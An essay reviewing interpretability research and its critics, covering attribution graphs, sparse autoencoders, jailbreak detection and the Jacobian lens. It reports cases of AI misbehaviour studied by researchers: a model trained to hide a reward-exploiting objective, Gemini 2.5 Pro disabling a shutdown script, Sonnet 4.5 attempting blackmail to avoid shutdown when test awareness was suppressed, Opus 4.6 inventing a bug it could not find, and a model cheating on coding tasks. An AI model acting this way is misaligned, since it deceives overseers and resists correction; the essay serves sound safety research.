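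When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group of features for naming capitals, the model completed the sentence with something else. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This test would have failed if the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers had chosen their labels and groups before they measured any effects.

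The researchers were sometimes wrong about what they would find, which is a good sign for the method. They expected the model to choose each rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. But after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the next line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

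### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Nobody can interpret the graphs' error terms, and the first version of the method took the attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention.

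The researchers describe massive complexity as their most consistent finding, and think a faithful account of even a simple answer would need an overwhelmingly large graph. They also warn that an audit with this method would quite likely miss a dangerous computation. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the method would find such a goal a quarter of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 7.7%.

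When the method works, a practiced reader can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, although confirming it takes longer.

### An audit with a known answer

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether such tools help an auditor. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers the way human raters would. The researchers gave their model documents describing biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit other biases described in the documents, which it had never been rewarded for exploiting,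 so it had learned a general strategy of seeking high scores from reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective. This shows that access matters, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data that described the biases.

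Lindsey and colleagues later drew attribution graphs for the same model, this time already knowing its objective. One feature represented the biases described in the documents. It was active in all 100 short exchanges formatted as conversations with an assistant, but in only 1 of 100 without that formatting. Training had apparently tied the objective to the assistant character. When asked about law schools, the model also recommended calling the emergency number in 42% of 50 samples and voting in 56%. After the researchers suppressed the features related to the biases, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

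The habit of suggesting chocolate came mostly from a pathway that did not involve those features, perhaps because the researchers had trained that habit directly. An auditor who removed the general strategy might therefore leave some habits in place.

### The argument from compression

About two months after these results, Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They repeat the case for studying higher-level patterns first, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without tracking every molecule.

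Hendrycks and Hiscott's most specific argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If such a short explanation were adequate, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same job. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and they think it will leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

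This is a convincing argument against trying to explain a whole model in a paragraph. But an auditor usually asks something narrower, such as whether a model is hiding an objective, and the answer could be short even if the model is enormous. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Researchers can draw an attribution graph for an unusual prompt once they have it, but the graph won't show which other prompts to worry about.

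Hendrycks and Hiscott then list five disappointments:

- Feature visualization, from 2015, generates images that strongly activate a neuron. Some neurons seemed to detect whiskers or other clear features, but many respond to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision. In 2020, researchers found that some maps barely changed when they set layers of the model to random values.
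- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. With a different dataset, the pattern vanished.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components of its Chinchilla model that handled one task. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

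They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The list supports only the weaker conclusion that early results in this field often don't hold up. Saliency maps don't describe mechanisms, and an attribution graph takes hours, whereas the Chinchilla analysis took months. The essay mentions neither the graphs nor the audit of the hidden objective. It also recommends representation engineering without holding it to the same standard, although the original version steered slightly worse than sparse autoencoders in AxBench.

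### DeepMind's test and change of direction

The result on harmful intent is the strongest on the list. Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could do something useful that simpler tools could not. The task was to recognize harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks.

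A linear probe, which uses all the activations at once, detected jailbreaks almost perfectly, even on new examples. Smith and colleagues had expected a detector built from a few clear features to cope better with new jailbreaks, because it would pick up fewer accidental patterns. But a single feature from the autoencoder could not even fit the training data, and a detector using about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new examples. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Even a linear probe did worse when given the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals, so the copy had probably lost relevant information.

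The features did help the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results in finding accidental patterns and spotting poor data with simpler methods that don't use autoencoders. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

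DeepMind's team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders and later gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal, as Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the task took priority over allowing shutdown. When the team stated clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

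Hendrycks commented under the post that this outcome was "entirely foreseeable". He has a point about complete reverse-engineering, but Nanda and colleagues think partial understanding has already helped with safety, and Nanda told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". Nanda and colleagues also think sparse autoencoders are good at finding things nobody was looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in a position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that most of the negative results are about acting on known concepts, and most of the positive ones are about discovering unknown ones. This matters for auditing, because an auditor often doesn't know what to look for.

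### Is running the model the only way to know?

Peter Park's *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) had already given a more theoretical reason for pessimism. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. A computationally irreducible system allows no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what it will do is to let it run. Ecologists have argued that ecosystems are irreducible in this sense. Park thought an advanced AI system interacting with its environment probably would be too, which would make studying its circuits a poor substitute for running it under secure conditions. He expected simplified models to make some reliable predictions, but only narrow ones.

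Erik Jenner, an alignment researcher, replied that people can learn important general facts from internal details without predicting every action. Someone who knows roughly how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its exact moves without running it. Jenner imagined researchers finding a computation that checks whether an AI system is still in a training sandbox. If they altered the result of that check, the system might start trying to scam the simulated people in the sandbox. He called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but nothing in Park's argument ruled it out. Jenner also asked how anyone could detect deception just by running a model that might recognize the test.

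Other readers noted that researchers can read and alter every number in a network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. This weakens Park's analogy, which relied heavily on the failure of the Human Brain Project. Another reader objected that "irreducible" implies predictability is all or nothing, when it is a matter of degree. Park conceded some of this and said he mainly doubted whether interpretability could advance fast enough, a reasonable concern that no longer depends on irreducibility.

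Something close to Jenner's scenario happened three years later, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model's rate of misbehavior in Anthropic's alignment tests rose from zero to about 8%, so simply running the model had given the wrong answer. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stressed that a plain steering vector had been enough and that ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed nothing. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector.

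### Words a model is ready to say

The newest evidence comes from another tool that does not trace circuits. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations at any layer into a ranked list of words. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t,

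where *h*_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and *h*_final,t′ is the one at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first vector would alter the second. They averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*_ℓ and then apply the model's own final step, which turns activations into scores for words.

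The lens is useful because it averages effects across texts. If moving the activations in some direction raises the score for "fake" by 1 in every text, the average is 1, but if it raises the score by 5 in half of the texts and lowers it by 5 in the other half, the average is zero. The lens therefore shows which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, whether or not the model says them.

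Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. When they suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, examined the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic had invited their commentary, and its researchers revised the original paper partly in response to their questions.

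Anthropic now also uses interpretability to examine models before release. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which the model received fabricated search results and ignored them without comment. With the lens, Gurnee and colleagues found "fake", "injection" and "fraud" among the top words while the model was reading the results, so it had apparently detected the fabrication. In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the model failed to find a bug it had been asked for and switched to inventing one. The word "panic" appeared at the point where it switched.

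These vivid examples are easy to over-interpret. Reading 25 words at each of 50 layers for every token in a 500-token transcript produces 625,000 words. Many will be repeats, but a reader can probably find something fitting among them. Systematic comparisons are better evidence, and Gurnee and colleagues made several.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in the large majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds. The researchers also removed directions for ordinary words such as "experiment" and "experimental", so the removal may have affected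 more than the model's ability to recognize tests.

They also applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words on all kinds of prompts, including plain arithmetic, and never for a comparison model without the objective. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, an older and simpler version of the tool. But the researchers already knew which words to count, and most of the others on the list were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat". An auditor without that knowledge might have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

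Another comparison used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. As this model began to answer ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick", which almost never appeared for a comparison model. However, the lens already showed these words once the model had been trained on documents about cheating, before it was rewarded for any cheating. The lens may therefore pick up a topic from training as well as an intention, which limits its use for detecting an intention to cheat.

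The riskiest prediction drawn from the comparison with the brain concerned training. If a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to speak, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it acts when nobody interrupts it. Gurnee and colleagues paused Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks and trained it only on ethical reflections it might give at that point. Its behavior improved in tasks without interruptions, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement.

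Other people can already use the lens. The website Neuronpedia offers readings for open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. But the lens mainly covers concepts the model can express in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues caution that a well-practiced bad habit might not involve these representations at all.

### Has bottom-up explanation failed?

Hendrycks and Woodside's pessimism about taking systems apart has held up so far for complete explanations of large models, and many of the people who tried hardest to produce them now agree. Nanda and colleagues still see complete reverse-engineering as far out of reach, though they don't rule it out. But the work has produced useful results, contrary to the claim that it has had no returns. Lindsey and colleagues predicted that changing one intermediate step would change a model's answer from Austin to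 Sacramento, and it did. Sparse autoencoders also helped teams find an objective they knew nothing about, though nobody can say how much the autoencoders helped.

Hendrycks and Hiscott were closer to the truth about which tools would help with safety soonest. They recommended working with patterns across many activations, and vectors, probes and the Jacobian lens all do this without requiring a circuit. But most of the people who used these tools in the audits came from mechanistic interpretability, and they chose the tools because they worked. Gurnee and colleagues took their hypothesis from neuroscience, and Smith and colleagues got their result by comparing methods on a task, so neither group needed the premise that complex systems resist analysis.

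It is also unclear whether complexity caused the failures. Smith and colleagues give two possible reasons why their autoencoders missed harmful intent. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe succeeded by combining many others. That would fit the complex-systems view. Or the autoencoder may have failed to learn a concept that the model does have, and a better autoencoder could find it. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.
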